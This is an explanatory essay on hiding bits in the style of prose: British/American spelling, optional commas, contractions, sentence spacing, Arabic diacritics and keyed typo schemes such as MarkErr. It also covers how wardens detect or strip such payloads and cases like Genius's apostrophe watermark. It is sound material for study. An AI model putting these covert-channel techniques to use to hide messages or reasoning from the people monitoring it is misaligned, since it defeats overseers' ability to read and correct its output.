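# Hidden bits in spelling, punctuation and style: how much prose can carry, who notices, and whether rewriting removes them

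## What it means to hide bits in the style of a text

A correspondent can write "Good morning Albert how are you?" or "Good morning Albert, how are you?", and the meaning is the same. If the correspondent and Albert have agreed beforehand that a comma after his name stands for 1 and a missing comma for 0, the greeting also carries one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, while anyone else who reads it sees only a greeting.

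Steganography, from the Greek for "covered writing", means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message but doesn't hide that it exists. An early example of steganography appears in Herodotus, who tells how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet. In the sixteenth century, Francis Bacon hid information in a text by varying its fonts.

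The cover text is the ordinary text that hides a message, and the payload is the hidden message, counted in bits. A carrier site is a place where the writer could have chosen another form without changing the meaning. English has many, such as the choice between "colour" and "color", "do not" and "don't", or one long sentence and two short ones. Three sites with two forms each allow eight combinations and so carry three bits, and n such sites carry at most n bits. *Modern Text Hiding, Text Steganalysis, and Applications* (Taleby Ahvanooey, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an embedding procedure that turns each letter into eight bits, so hiding the name "Berlin" would take 48 such sites.

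The greeting to Albert, which comes from *A New Approach to SMS Steganography using Mathematical Equations* (2016), also shows that a carrier site depends on the genre. People often leave that comma out when they text. In a solicitor's letter the same omission looks like a slip, and a run of them looks odd. According to the paper, the difficulty is to put the marks only where they arouse no suspicion. An assessor therefore needs to know both the possible forms and how often a given writer or genre uses each one when there is no payload.

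### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, introduced the field's standard scenario in a 1984 paper. Alice and Bob are in separate prison cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, who delivers only what he can read and finds innocent. He would end the correspondence if he saw an encrypted letter, so they have to hide their plan in an innocent-looking one.

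According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Simmons used the story to draw academic attention to a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle out more. The hidden channel Simmons described in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* was in the authentication bits, which let a receiver check that a message is genuine, rather than in the wording. Out of r such bits, the sender could use some smaller number l for a covert message. This left the open message unchanged but reduced the authentication from r bits to r − l. A writer can use an optional comma in a similar way, because the open message doesn't need it.

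A passive warden only tries to detect a payload in the text, while an active warden alters the text in transit to destroy any payload it may carry. Anderson and Petitcolas give examples of the active kind from twentieth-century postal censorship. Censors deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the exact word had mattered. Wardens can also forge messages. In 1586 the English secret police added a postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots, asking the chief conspirator for the names of the six gentlemen who were to kill Elizabeth, and they got the names.

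Both kinds of warden are assumed to know the method. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work in 1883, cryptographers have assumed that the opponent knows how a system works, so its security must rest on the key, a secret that sender and receiver share. In a style channel, the key determines which sites count and what each form means. A ten-page memo might have forty places where a comma is optional. The key picks out nine of them, and a comma means 1 at some and 0 at others. A warden without the key can't tell which nine carry bits or how to read them. Many designs also use the key to encrypt the payload. Bennett (2004), in *Linguistic Steganography*, assumes that the sender does this before hiding the payload, and Taleby Ahvanooey and colleagues include the step in their procedure. Even a warden who finds the right nine places then gets only bits that look random.

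A key can also remove the need for a fixed list of sites. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine that Alice's word processor computes one bit from each finished sentence with a keyed hash function, which turns any string of text into a number nobody can predict without the key. If the bit is not the next one in her payload, which happens for about half the sentences, the word processor beeps and she rewords the sentence. She can use any wording that gives the right bit, so no particular comma or contraction stands for anything, and a warden who tallies variants one by one has no fixed code to find. The weakness is that changing a single character anywhere in a sentence gives that sentence a new random bit.

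Anderson and Petitcolas say that how far a key helps against an active warden depends on whether the content can be cleanly separated from the features the sender uses to hide bits. In a photograph the two are hard to separate. The warden doesn't know which points carry the message and can add only so much noise before he spoils the picture, so he reduces how much the channel can carry without closing it. But a warden who knows every equivalence the sender uses, and who can change all of them without harming the content, may be able to block the channel completely. Much of style is closer to this second case. A warden can expand every "don't" in a document to "do not" without knowing which ones the key selected.

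### Three reasons to mark a text

People hide bits in text for different purposes, and what counts as failure depends on the purpose. In secret communication, which is the prisoners' case, the channel has failed once the warden knows it exists, even if he cannot read any of the hidden message. Bennett applies the same standard to steganalysis (the detection of hidden messages by statistical or machine-learning tests), where the analyst succeeds by establishing that there is a message. A secret message must therefore above all go unnoticed, and it must survive editing only if an active warden or an ordinary copy-editor stands between sender and receiver.

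One way to trace a leak is to give each recipient a slightly different copy, which Anderson and Petitcolas call fingerprinting. They recount that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s, "apparently" had word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing between words, to trace disloyal ministers. The payload is tiny, since five bits are enough to tell 32 recipients apart, and five carrier sites would supply them. But the mark must escape the leaker's notice, because a minister who knows of it will rephrase the text before leaking it, and it must also survive whatever happens to the text on the way to the newspaper. Word spacing is lost when someone retypes the page, but a choice between "do not" and "don't" survives if the typist copies faithfully.

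Fingerprints have a weakness, because two recipients can compare their copies and see where they differ. A handful of plain spelling variants offers no protection against this. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a scheme for encrypted films and recordings that does offer some, since more than four customers had to pool what they held before they could remove all the evidence against them.

In watermarking, as Anderson and Petitcolas use the word, an owner who wants to prove authorship puts the same mark into every copy, so comparing copies reveals nothing. Everybody may know that the mark is there, and its traces may even show up in statistics, so invisibility matters much less, but the mark must survive. An attacker wins by removing it or by adding so many more marks that a court cannot tell which is genuine.

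### Where style stands among the methods

Style is one of several places to hide bits in text. Some methods leave the wording unchanged and instead add spaces, shift lines, replace a letter with an identical-looking one that has a different computer code, or insert zero-width characters, which are stored in the file but don't appear on screen. These marks may not survive the software they pass through. In tests by Taleby Ahvanooey and colleagues, Gmail blocked one zero-width character and Apple's iOS would not transmit another. Other methods choose between synonyms, such as "can" and "is able". Few synonyms fit everywhere, so Chang and Clark, in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution*, check each candidate against a large Google collection of short word sequences. In the newest methods, a language model writes the whole text. The model gives a probability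 to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the hidden bits guide the choice among them. A receiver with the same model and opening prompt then recovers the bits from the words.

Specialists disagree about how to classify spelling and punctuation. The most extensive recent account, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* by Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), covers 148 methods of hiding and 60 of detection. It sorts the methods that alter an existing text into format-based, lexicon-based and rewriting-based ones. The format-based group includes changes to punctuation, spaces, fonts and British or American spelling ("colour" or "color"). Yan, Chu and colleagues argue that these methods exploit the physical features of the symbols and leave the linguistic content alone, so strictly speaking they fall outside linguistic steganography. They treat regional vocabulary as a kind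 of synonym, so choosing between "lift" and "elevator" does count as linguistic. Recasting a sentence belongs in the rewriting-based group.

Bennett had already classed deliberate misspellings as a format-based method in 2004, and *A Technical Review on Comparison and Estimation of Steganographic Tools* (2025) does the same. But *Experimenting with the Novel Approaches in Text Steganography* (2012) classes punctuation as a syntactic method, because the choice of form is arbitrary, and adds that punctuation can hide very little data. The 2016 paper on text messages also puts punctuation under linguistic steganography. The scheme that differs most from Yan and colleagues' is an earlier one described in *A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (2021). It treats spelling as a semantic method and ambiguous punctuation and typing errors as syntactic methods, all of them linguistic.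 *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods*, by Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues (2025), classifies methods by the kind of change instead, so altering a value in a text falls under the same heading as altering a value in network traffic or a file system.

The argument from physical features fits fonts and spaces better than it fits spelling. "Colour" and "color" contain different letters, and that difference survives retyping, while a font does not. Because of these labels, a reader who looks only for work on linguistic steganography may miss the studies of spelling, and a detection rate for "linguistic" methods may not apply to punctuation. Published accounts also differ on which methods people use most. *A Survey On Semantic Steganography Systems* (2022) lists format-based methods as the most used, whereas Yan and colleagues call linguistic steganography the dominant category in text.

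Yan and colleagues report that researchers mainly altered existing texts until language models could write fluently, and that since about 2019 the field has moved to generating new ones. The shift is mostly because generated texts can hold more hidden bits. A sender can change an existing text in only a limited number of places, whereas a model can draw on its whole vocabulary at every step. Generation also allows proofs of security under formal definitions, which the older methods lack.

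Small choices of style still matter, partly because they occur in all prose, including prose written for another purpose. Someone who has to send the real minutes of a meeting cannot easily change what they report to fit a hidden message, but can choose where to put the optional commas. These choices also need no special software. Two people can hide bits in commas with a pencil and a short agreed list. Hiding bits in generated text requires both sides to keep their models and prompts in step. Yan and colleagues note that the same computation can give different results on different machines, that the receiver's software may cut the text into different pieces from the sender's, and that most methods need access to the inner workings of a model. They write that the field still lacks ready-to-use software. Prose is also hard to monitor because there is so much of it. *Towards Linguistic Steganography*,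 a set of slides from 2004, points out that checking images on the web might be manageable but checking everything people write to each other hardly is, and that such messages travel over almost any medium.

Anyone who must judge a possible channel of this kind in a given body of text has four questions to answer, and the order matters, because each answer feeds the next:

1. Where are the sites? A pair of forms counts only if this writer, in this genre, could have used either.
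2. How many bits can they carry? The number of sites sets a ceiling, and the capacity, the largest number of bits a text can carry under a stated condition, falls below it once the sender has to respect baseline rates.
3. Who notices? A human reader and a statistical test pick up different things, and both become more likely to notice as the sender uses more of the available room.
4. What survives rewriting? An editor may apply normalisation, which replaces every variant with one fixed form by rule, or paraphrase, which recasts whole sentences in new words. The measure of the damage is the flip rate, the share of hidden bits that the receiver then reads wrongly.

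## Spelling variants, optional punctuation and contractions

The easiest carrier sites to find are those where convention accepts two forms. Dictionaries list both "judgement" and "judgment", style guides differ on the comma before the last "and" in a list, and grammars give both "do not" and "don't". The sender and receiver let one form stand for 0 and the other for 1. These features differ in how often they occur and how freely the writer can choose between the forms. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, about 270 words in the version most often reprinted, is a convenient text for counting such sites.

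### Spelling

Mohammad Shirali-Shahreza described the best-known English method in *Text Steganography by Changing Words Spelling* (2008). Sender and receiver share a list of words that British and American writers spell differently. For each listed word in the cover text, the sender picks the spelling that matches the next bit, say British for 1 and American for 0. "The centre has painted its theater a darker colour" then carries the bits 101. The receiver needs only the list, not the original text, to decode the message.

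Hardly anyone writes a sentence that mixes the British "theatre" with the American "center" and "color". *A New Approach to SMS Steganography using Mathematical Equations* rates the method as insecure for this reason and recommends using only words that look much alike in both varieties, such as "fiber" and "fibre". That may help with a reader who is skimming, but a spelling checker will still flag "litre" in an American document.

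Such words are also scarce. The Gettysburg Address contains one, "honored", or about four per 1,000 words. At that rate, the 48 bits for the name "Berlin" would need about 13,000 words of cover text. The rate depends heavily on the subject, since a paint catalogue uses "colour" often and a tax return may not use it at all. Names and quotations reduce the supply further. "Pearl Harbor" and "the Labour Party" keep their spelling in every country, so a program that uses only a word list will eventually produce "Pearl Harbour".

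Lockwood and Curran, in *Text based steganography* (2017), compared a UK/US spelling algorithm with extra spaces, synonym replacement and Wayner's mimic functions, which generate new text that imitates the statistics of ordinary text. They compared the methods on speed, capacity, complexity, size and how easily an opponent could compromise them. They concluded that a sender should combine several schemes, and compress and encrypt the payload before hiding it. Compression matters a good deal when sites are this rare. A five-bit code, which is enough for a 26-letter alphabet, would reduce "Berlin" from 48 sites to 30.

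A writer can use either -ise or -ize without mixing British and American spelling, because British usage accepts both. Oxford University Press prefers "organize", and most British newspapers print "organise". The suffix is also more common than "colour" in official prose, which often uses words such as "authorise", "prioritise" and "summarise". Some words allow no choice, since "advertise", "surprise" and "exercise" take only -ise and "capsize" takes only -ize. Words like "analyse" take a z only in American spelling. American writers have no choice between -ise and -ize, and British writers usually pick one ending and keep to it, so even their spelling carries far less than one bit per word.

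Hyphens offer more freedom, since fewer people have a settled habit. "Email" and "e-mail" are both in use, as are "cooperate" and "co-operate", and an inattentive writer may use both forms in one document. The Gettysburg Address has "battle-field", which a modern editor would write as one word. A sender has to avoid pairs in which the hyphen changes the meaning, such as "re-sign" (sign again) and "resign" (quit), or "twenty-odd guests" (roughly twenty) and "twenty odd guests" (twenty strange ones). Whether a hyphen is optional can also depend on where the words appear in the sentence. Many editors hyphenate "a decision-making body" but not "the art of decision making".

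A number can carry a bit through the choice between "twelve" and "12". Writers are free to choose roughly where style guides differ. The Associated Press spells out one to nine and uses figures from 10, while *The Chicago Manual of Style* generally spells out whole numbers up to one hundred. A writer with no stated house style can therefore use either form for most numbers between ten and a hundred. Figures look wrong at the start of a sentence, and words look wrong in a table or a measurement such as "12 mg". Other alternatives are grammatical but unlikely to be used, such as "87" for Lincoln's "four score and seven".

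The list method also works for long and short forms. Khan Farhan Rafat's *Enhanced Text Steganography in SMS* (2009) applies it to words and their abbreviations in text messages, where people shorten freely. *Communication in Veil Enhanced Paradigm for ASCII Text Files* describes a related scheme in which a two-column table pairs phrases with their acronyms, such as "as soon as possible" with "ASAP", and the choice of column gives the bit. *Hiding Information in Reversible English Transforms for a Blind Receiver* (Banawan and Kamel, 2015) proposes the same for the names of months, for "doctor" and "Dr", and for "international" and "Intl."

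The forms in these pairs are less interchangeable than they look in a table. Writers can shorten "Doctor" to "Dr" before a surname, but "she went to see the Dr" is a slip or a text message. *A New Approach to SMS Steganography using Mathematical Equations* includes R.S.V.P. and P.S. among its examples, but hardly anyone ends a letter with "Post Script" written out, so a sender who did would be conspicuous.

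### Optional marks in Arabic and Russian

Some scripts leave much more of the spelling to the writer. Arabic letters mostly stand for consonants and long vowels, and small marks above or below them show the short vowels. Newspapers omit nearly all of these marks, while the Qur'an and children's books include them. Without marks, the letters k-t-b can be read as *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"), and the reader decides from the context.

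In *Arabic Diacritics Based Steganography* (2007), Aabed, Awaideh and colleagues used these marks to hide bits. Of the eight marks they used, the *fatha*, which stands for a short *a*, is about as common as the other seven combined, so they used it for 1 and any of the others for 0. The sender starts with a fully marked text. To hide a 1, the sender keeps the next *fatha* and deletes any other marks before it. To hide a 0, the sender keeps the next mark that isn't a *fatha* and deletes any *fathas* before it. The receiver reads the remaining marks in order.

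Because of the even split, each mark has about a one-in-two chance of matching the bit the sender wants, so each bit uses two marks on average, one kept and one deleted. A word with four marks carries about two bits, and 1,000 such words carry about 2,000. The American and British word list yielded four bits in 1,000 words of English. The method deletes about half the marks, but printed Arabic usually has either nearly all of them or very few, so a half-marked page looks odd to anyone who reads the language. An ordinary news article can't serve as cover text because it has no marks to delete.

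Most printed Russian replaces the letter ё, pronounced "yo", with plain е, and readers recognise the word without the dots. The official rules of 1956 ask for the dots mainly where a reader might otherwise misread a word, and in books for beginners. A sender can let ё stand for 1 and е for 0 in common words such as ещё ("still") and её ("her"). The sender can't choose freely between все ("everyone") and всё ("everything"), or between узнаем ("we will find out") and узнаём ("we are finding out"), because the dots change the meaning. Russian writers also tend to either type the dots or leave them out, so a mixture stands out like "centre" next to "theater".

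Another Persian and Arabic method uses the dots that form part of the letters. *A New Approach to SMS Steganography using Mathematical Equations* reports that 18 of the 32 Persian letters have such dots, compared with two in English. The sender moves a dot slightly from its normal height to mark a bit. This changes the drawn shape of the letter but not the spelling, so retyping the text removes the payload.

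### Commas, dashes and brackets

The standard reference for hiding data in punctuation is *Techniques for Data Hiding* (1996) by Bender, Gruhl and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory. Their example is the serial comma, the one before "and" in a list. Both "bread, butter, and milk" and "bread, butter and milk" are correct, so the comma can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. They group this with the controlled use of contractions and abbreviations, and expect such methods to yield only several bits per kilobyte of text.

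A kilobyte of English is about 170 words. If "several" means three to five, the estimate is 18 to 29 bits per 1,000 words for all these devices together. The serial comma alone must supply far fewer, because it needs a list of at least three items with a conjunction before the last. The Gettysburg Address has no such list, since "of the people, by the people, for the people" has three items but no "and".

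American book publishers mostly require the serial comma, and British and American newspapers mostly omit it, so a writer bound by either house style can't use it to hide a bit. Other writers can, except in lists where the comma decides the meaning. A Maine law, for example, denied overtime pay for a series of activities that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable food. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy distributed milk but did not pack it. With a comma after "shipment", distribution would have been a separate activity and the drivers would have had no claim. Without the comma, the phrase could be read as covering packing alone, whether for shipment or for distribution. In 2017 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the text ambiguous and decided for the drivers, and the dairy settled the next year for $5 million. Under Maine's own drafting manual, legislators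 were supposed to leave the serial comma out.

Commas after opening phrases are much more common, because so many sentences begin with a time or a place. "On Friday the committee met" and "On Friday, the committee met" are equally good, and most guides leave the comma after a short phrase to the writer. The comma becomes harder to omit as the phrase gets longer, and in some sentences omitting it causes a misreading, as in "Before eating the children washed their hands". A pair of commas around a clause can change the meaning. "The drivers who had signed were paid" implies that some had not signed, while "The drivers, who had signed, were paid" means that all of them had. A tool that checks only whether a comma is grammatically possible will count this as a carrier site, although a carrier site must keep the same meaning with or without the commas.

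An aside in the middle of a sentence can stand between commas, dashes or brackets. The choice gives log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, if all three are equally natural, but usually they aren't. Brackets play an aside down, dashes make it more prominent, and an aside that contains a comma reads badly between two more. The writer also has to change two visible marks to make this one choice. The kind of dash (long without spaces or shorter with spaces) is in principle a separate site, but the publisher or the word processor tends to fix it for the whole document.

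Punctuation can also reveal a change made elsewhere in the sentence. Banawan and Kamel hide a bit in the order of clauses. "Because she was tired, she went to sleep" stands for 0 and "She went to sleep, because she was tired" for 1. The second version keeps its comma, though most English writers would omit it before a "because" clause at the end of a sentence. Their example "You need to eat healthier, if you want to lose weight" has the same extra comma. A text altered this way may contain an unusual number of commas before "because" and "if", which a warden could count without analysing the clauses.

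Bender, Gruhl and colleagues had doubts about their own method. They warned that even casual readers notice inconsistent punctuation, and that changing punctuation can sometimes affect clarity or meaning.

### Contractions and other small changes of grammar

Contractions look like a better channel than commas. The long and short forms mean the same in most sentences, many people mix them without thinking, and a receiver can find them with a simple search. Writers can contract a pronoun with a following "am", "is", "are", "have", "had", "will" or "would", and many auxiliary verbs with a following "not". If the long form stands for 0 and the short form for 1, "We're late and we do not have the key" carries the bits 1 and 0, in that order.

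Grammar rules the short form out in several places:

- A verb that ends its clause, with nothing after it, stays long. "Yes, it is" can't become "Yes, it's", and "I know where they are" can't become "I know where they're". Contractions with "not" are exempt, so "No, they aren't" is fine.
- "Am not" has no standard short form of its own. "I'm not" contracts the pronoun, and "aren't I?" exists only as a question.
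- Questions change their word order. "Don't you agree?" expands to "Do you not agree?", so a program that merely swaps the words produces "Do not you agree?"
- "Let's go" is a suggestion to the listener, but "Let us go" may be a plea to a jailer.

A sender's program also has to distinguish "he's" for "he is" from "he's" for "he has", and both from the possessive in "the warden's letter". The receiver only has to check whether the apostrophe is there at each agreed site. Some sites have three possible forms, such as "it is not", "it's not" and "it isn't". Choosing among them could carry about 1.58 bits if the writer used each equally often.

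Contractions depend on genre more than the other features in this group do. Douglas Biber, in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), found more than forty per 1,000 words in face-to-face conversation and almost none in academic prose. The Gettysburg Address has eleven places where grammar would permit a contraction ("we are engaged", "we can not" three times, "shall not perish" and so on), or about 40 per 1,000 words, and Lincoln used the long form in all of them. A program that counted sites by grammar alone would give the speech a capacity of eleven bits, but a single "shan't perish from the earth" would expose the sender. Writers of chatty email and blog posts are closer to having a real choice, though the long form can sound stern there, as "I do not agree" does compared with "I don't agree".

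Murphy and Vogel (2007), in *The syntax of concealment*, measured a wider set of small grammatical changes. Their prototype applied reversible changes of syntax to a large collection of newspaper text without altering the meaning or the style. It achieved 0.3 bits per sentence, and 96 per cent of the output passed when they tested it on people. At twenty words per sentence, that is 15 bits per 1,000 words, close to the lower end of the range that follows from Bender's estimate.

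For these figures, Murphy and Vogel assumed a perfect parser (the software that works out a sentence's grammatical structure). Real parsers make mistakes, which would produce more bad sentences. If the 4 per cent failure rate applies to each change separately, 100 changes would leave about four errors for a reader to find. Hiding 100 random bits takes only about 50 changes, because about half the bits already match the original wording, so it would leave about two errors.

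Banawan and Kamel claim more than three bits per sentence, ten times as much. Some of their changes are similarly modest, such as swapping the names in "Sally and Peter took a walk" or splitting a phrasal verb, so that "He filled up the gas tank" becomes "He filled the gas tank up". They note that events in chronological order can't be swapped, and that a pronoun can't follow the particle ("tried it on", not "tried on it"). English has 3,134 phrasal verbs by the count they cite, and many can be split.

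Most of the extra capacity comes from adverbs. Banawan and Kamel propose encoding three bits in a sentence by inserting or omitting an adverb for each of the subject, verb and object, with suitable adverbs chosen from Google's corpus of books. But "Harry wants to play baseball" and "Harry really wants to play baseball" are different claims. Because the adverb changes the meaning, these places are not carrier sites, and their bits don't count. When the sender must preserve the content, Murphy and Vogel's 0.3 bits per sentence is the safer planning figure.

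### Marking copies to find a leaker

A few bits per page are far too few for correspondence but plenty for tracing a leak. Someone who sends out N copies needs a different pattern of choices in each. If the text has n places with two options each, there are 2ⁿ patterns, so n must be at least log₂ N, rounded up. Ten places are enough for 1,000 recipients, and twenty for a million.

The tracer also has an easier task than the prisoner Bob, because the tracer keeps the original text and a table of who received which pattern. Banawan and Kamel design for a "blind" receiver, who has no copy of the original and must recognise every site from the altered version alone. A tracer doesn't need a general rule about commas, since a person can choose nine harmless places by hand and note them down.

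Elon Musk said on Twitter in October 2022 that Tesla had used such a mark to catch a leaker in 2008. By his account, the company sent everyone what looked like the same email, but each copy had a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences, "forming a binary signature that identified the leaker". The only evidence for the story is Musk's account, and he did not say how many people received the email. The arithmetic is plausible, since ten sentences have nine gaps, which allow 512 patterns, enough for a company of several hundred people.

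Bender, Gruhl and colleagues had described the same method in 1996 and put its rate at one bit per 160 characters, assuming that a sentence fills two lines of 80 characters. At that rate, nine bits need about 1,440 characters, or about 240 words. Two spaces after a full stop have an innocent explanation, because many people learned to type that way, and the extra space hardly shows in most fonts. But the method is fragile, because web browsers normally display a run of ordinary spaces as one and some word processors correct the spacing automatically.

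Orwant (1996), in *Data Hiding*, shows a finer version for printed pages. His program, CopySight, changed the width of the spaces between words while keeping both margins straight. This gives far more sites than sentence gaps do, because nearly every word is followed by a space. The article includes paragraphs marked at increasing strength so that readers can judge the effect for themselves.

Using the minimum number of sites also risks accusing the wrong person. Suppose a company gives 300 employees nine-bit patterns chosen at random from the 512 available. If one site changes on the way to the newspaper, the altered pattern will belong to another employee more than half the time. The company can guard against this by using more sites and choosing patterns so that any two differ in at least three places. A copy with one changed site is then still closer to its true owner's pattern than to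 anybody else's. The Hamming code, a standard method of correcting errors in digital data, supplies such patterns with a moderate number of extra sites.

| Recipients | Sites for a distinct copy each | Sites with a Hamming code that corrects one error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 7 | 11 |
| 300 | 9 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14 |

If a newspaper quotes only part of the document, the tracer can use only the sites in the quoted passage. Each legible site halves the number of suspects on average, so four would reduce 300 employees to about 19. That is enough to guide further inquiry but not to justify dismissing anyone.

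A tracer can keep each copy consistent by varying whole conventions instead of single instances, so that no reader comes across "centre" beside "theater". One copy uses -ise throughout and another -ize. The tracer could also vary the serial comma, "per cent" or "percent", "email" or "e-mail", "while" or "whilst", "ten" or "10", contractions or none, and long or short dashes. Eight conventions with two settings each give 256 different copies. A quoted paragraph may show several of the settings. The number of bits no longer grows with the length of the document, but a tracer with 200 recipients needs only eight.

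### The apostrophes at Genius

Orwant points out that copyright law offers a remedy only after an owner has detected the copying, and he saw hidden marks as a way for computers to detect it. Genius, a song lyrics website, used punctuation this way. It suspected that Google was displaying its transcriptions in the boxes above the search results, but this was hard to prove because two people transcribing the same song independently will produce nearly the same words.

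Lyrics are full of apostrophes, and from 2016 Genius marked songs by mixing straight and curly ones, which are different characters in a computer file but look almost alike on screen. In each marked song, the second, fifth, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes were curly and the rest straight. The first 22 spell "REDHANDED" in Morse code, with straight apostrophes as dots and curly ones as dashes. The first three are dot, dash, dot, which is R.

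The evidence lay in the pattern of apostrophes, although the phrase made a good headline when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in June 2019. Nobody could have read the phrase without knowing it in advance, because Morse code needs gaps between letters, and a run of dots and dashes without them can be divided in many ways. Genius only needed to check whether the same 22 choices appeared elsewhere. If a transcriber had picked each apostrophe by tossing a coin, the chance of a match would have been one in about 4.2 million per song. In practice, transcribers' software generally produces one kind of apostrophe throughout, so an unrelated copy would be unlikely to show the mixture at all. Genius alleged in its complaint that 43 per cent of a sample of 271 songs, or about 116, showed the pattern on Google.

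That is strong evidence that the text started at Genius, but it doesn't show who took it. The pattern was the same in every song and for every visitor, so in Anderson and Petitcolas's terms it was a watermark and could not identify a particular recipient. Google said it licensed lyrics from other companies. One of them, LyricFind, replied that the examples Genius had given it also appeared on many other lyrics sites, and that its staff might have unknowingly taken Genius's text from one of those.

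Genius put a second mark in the spaces of a song, replacing the 15th, 16th, 19th and 25th with a character of slightly different width. If those four count as dashes and the ordinary spaces as dots, the 15th through 28th spaces spell "GENIUS" in Morse code.

In December 2019 Genius sued Google and LyricFind in a New York state court. It could not sue for copyright infringement because songwriters and music publishers own the rights to the lyrics, and Genius only had licences to display them. It relied mainly on its terms of service, which forbade visitors to copy the site's content for commercial use, and on state unfair competition law. The defendants moved the case to federal court, where Judge Margo Brodie dismissed it in August 2020. The federal Copyright Act pre-empts state-law claims that protect essentially the same right, and she held that a claim for breaking a promise not to copy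 lyrics without permission fell into that category. The Second Circuit agreed in March 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2023. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so no court had to decide whether the apostrophes proved the copying.

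## Deliberate typing errors

Only a few words have separate British and American spellings, but people can mistype any word. A sender who lets "the" stand for 0 and "teh" for 1 can hide a bit in almost every sentence. But "teh" is an error, unlike "theatre" or "theater", so readers can see it and a spelling checker will flag it for correction. A typo counts as a carrier site only if readers can still tell which word the writer meant.

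Members of a cryptography mailing list were already arguing about hiding messages in misspellings in 2003. One called scrambled spelling a terrible way to do it, because nobody normally writes like that. Honig (2003), in *Simple inner transposition steganography*, replied that a sender need not misspell every word and could imitate the errors people really make. Those errors vary between people. Honig hit the wrong keys, while a friend whose illness had damaged his reading mixed up letters of similar shape.

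Jethani (2015) published a small program that hides a short secret, such as "1984", in the typos of a text file, but the receiver needs the original file to read the secret. MarkErr, a more elaborate system, does not need the original. *Information hiding through errors* (Topkara, Topkara and Atallah, 2007) presents the system, and Topkara's doctoral thesis, *New Designs for Improving the Efficiency and Resilience of Natural Language Watermarking* (2007), gives the full procedure. MarkErr is meant for emails, blogs and forum posts, where readers expect some errors. One version is a watermark meant to survive an active warden, and the other is meant to carry secret messages without a passive warden noticing.

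### How a word comes to carry a bit

The watermarking program first sorts its vocabulary into groups. Each group contains a word, its synonyms and any likely misspellings of these that are not themselves words. "Aircraft", "airplane", "jetliner", "airplan" and "arcraft" belong to one group, and the program treats them as the same word. Some misspellings could belong to several groups. For example, "ake" could come from "cake" or "lake". The program uses the key to assign each of these misspellings to one group.

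Like the word processor that beeps at Alice, the program next uses a keyed hash function. It hashes the name of the word's group together with the number of times the group has occurred so far. If the last binary digit of the result is 1, the word carries a bit, and the digit before it gives the bit's value. About half of the eligible words therefore carry a bit. The same word can stand for 1 the first time it appears, for 0 the second time and for nothing the third time.

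The program then works through the text from left to right. Suppose the next bit of the payload is 1 and the next word that carries a bit is "party", whose hash ends in 01. Its value is 0, so the program tries typos. If the hash for "patty" ends in 11, writing "patty" gives the 1 it needs. If the hash for "parity" ends in 0, that typo stops the word from carrying a bit, but the program may use it anyway and put the 1 in the next available word. The program leaves a word alone if it already has the right value, which happens about half the time, so it makes about one typo for every two bits.

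The receiver, who has the key and the same word groups, computes the hashes and reads the values in order. The groups give some protection against tampering, because a warden who replaces "aircraft" with "airplane", or misspells it as "aircrft", doesn't change the value. A change that moves the word into another group has an even chance of flipping the bit.

### Choosing among the possible typos

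Several typos may give the right value. The program first looks for one that is a dictionary word, such as "patty" for "party" or "mat" for "man". Topkara calls these typos stealthy, and a simple spelling checker misses them because it looks up each word separately. The program uses a typo like "imlipcit" for "implicit", which any checker will underline, only when no stealthy typo gives the right value.

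It then chooses the typo that is hardest to correct. "Don't forget to bring the cake" could become "bring the ake" or "bring the cakw", and each differs from the original by one letter. The spelling checker ispell offers 26 corrections for "ake", among them "bake", "lake", "sake" and "take". For "cakw" it offers only "cake" and "caw". A warden can correct "cakw" almost without thinking, but he has to work out which word "ake" was meant to be.

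To compare typos, the program lists the words that a typist could have meant, for example all those within two letter changes. For each such word *a*, it estimates Pr(*a* | *t*), the probability that someone who typed *t* meant *a*. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

h(*t*) = −Σ Pr(*a* | *t*) log₂ Pr(*a* | *t*)

The sum runs over all listed words, and the program picks the typo with the largest h. If all 26 corrections of "ake" were equally likely, h would be log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Two equally likely corrections of "cakw" would give 1 bit. The true values are lower because some corrections are much more likely than others. Topkara describes an alternative rule that picks the typo whose likely corrections would mostly leave the hidden bit unchanged.

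The probabilities come from a model of typing errors by Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. In their model, the typist means to type a word *c*, and noise turns it into the typo *t*. The best correction is the word with the largest value of Pr(*c*) × Pr(*t* | *c*), which is how common the word is multiplied by how likely the slip is. They took the word frequencies from 44 million words of Associated Press newswire and estimated the likelihood of each slip by counting how often typists dropped, added, replaced or swapped particular letters.

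For the typo "acress", the model gives "acres" a probability of 45 per cent, "actress" 37 per cent and "across" 18 per cent, which makes h about 1.5 bits. The newswire had described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress", so "actress" was almost certainly right. The model ranks "acres" first because it uses only the misspelled word, not the sentence around it.

Ordinary typos are rarely this ambiguous. Kernighan and colleagues collected 14,742 typos over seven months. Of these, 47 per cent had exactly one possible correction within a single letter change or swap, and only 4 per cent had ten or more. MarkErr looks for typos with many possible corrections, so a warden could count the corrections for each typo and notice that the numbers are higher than for ordinary typos.

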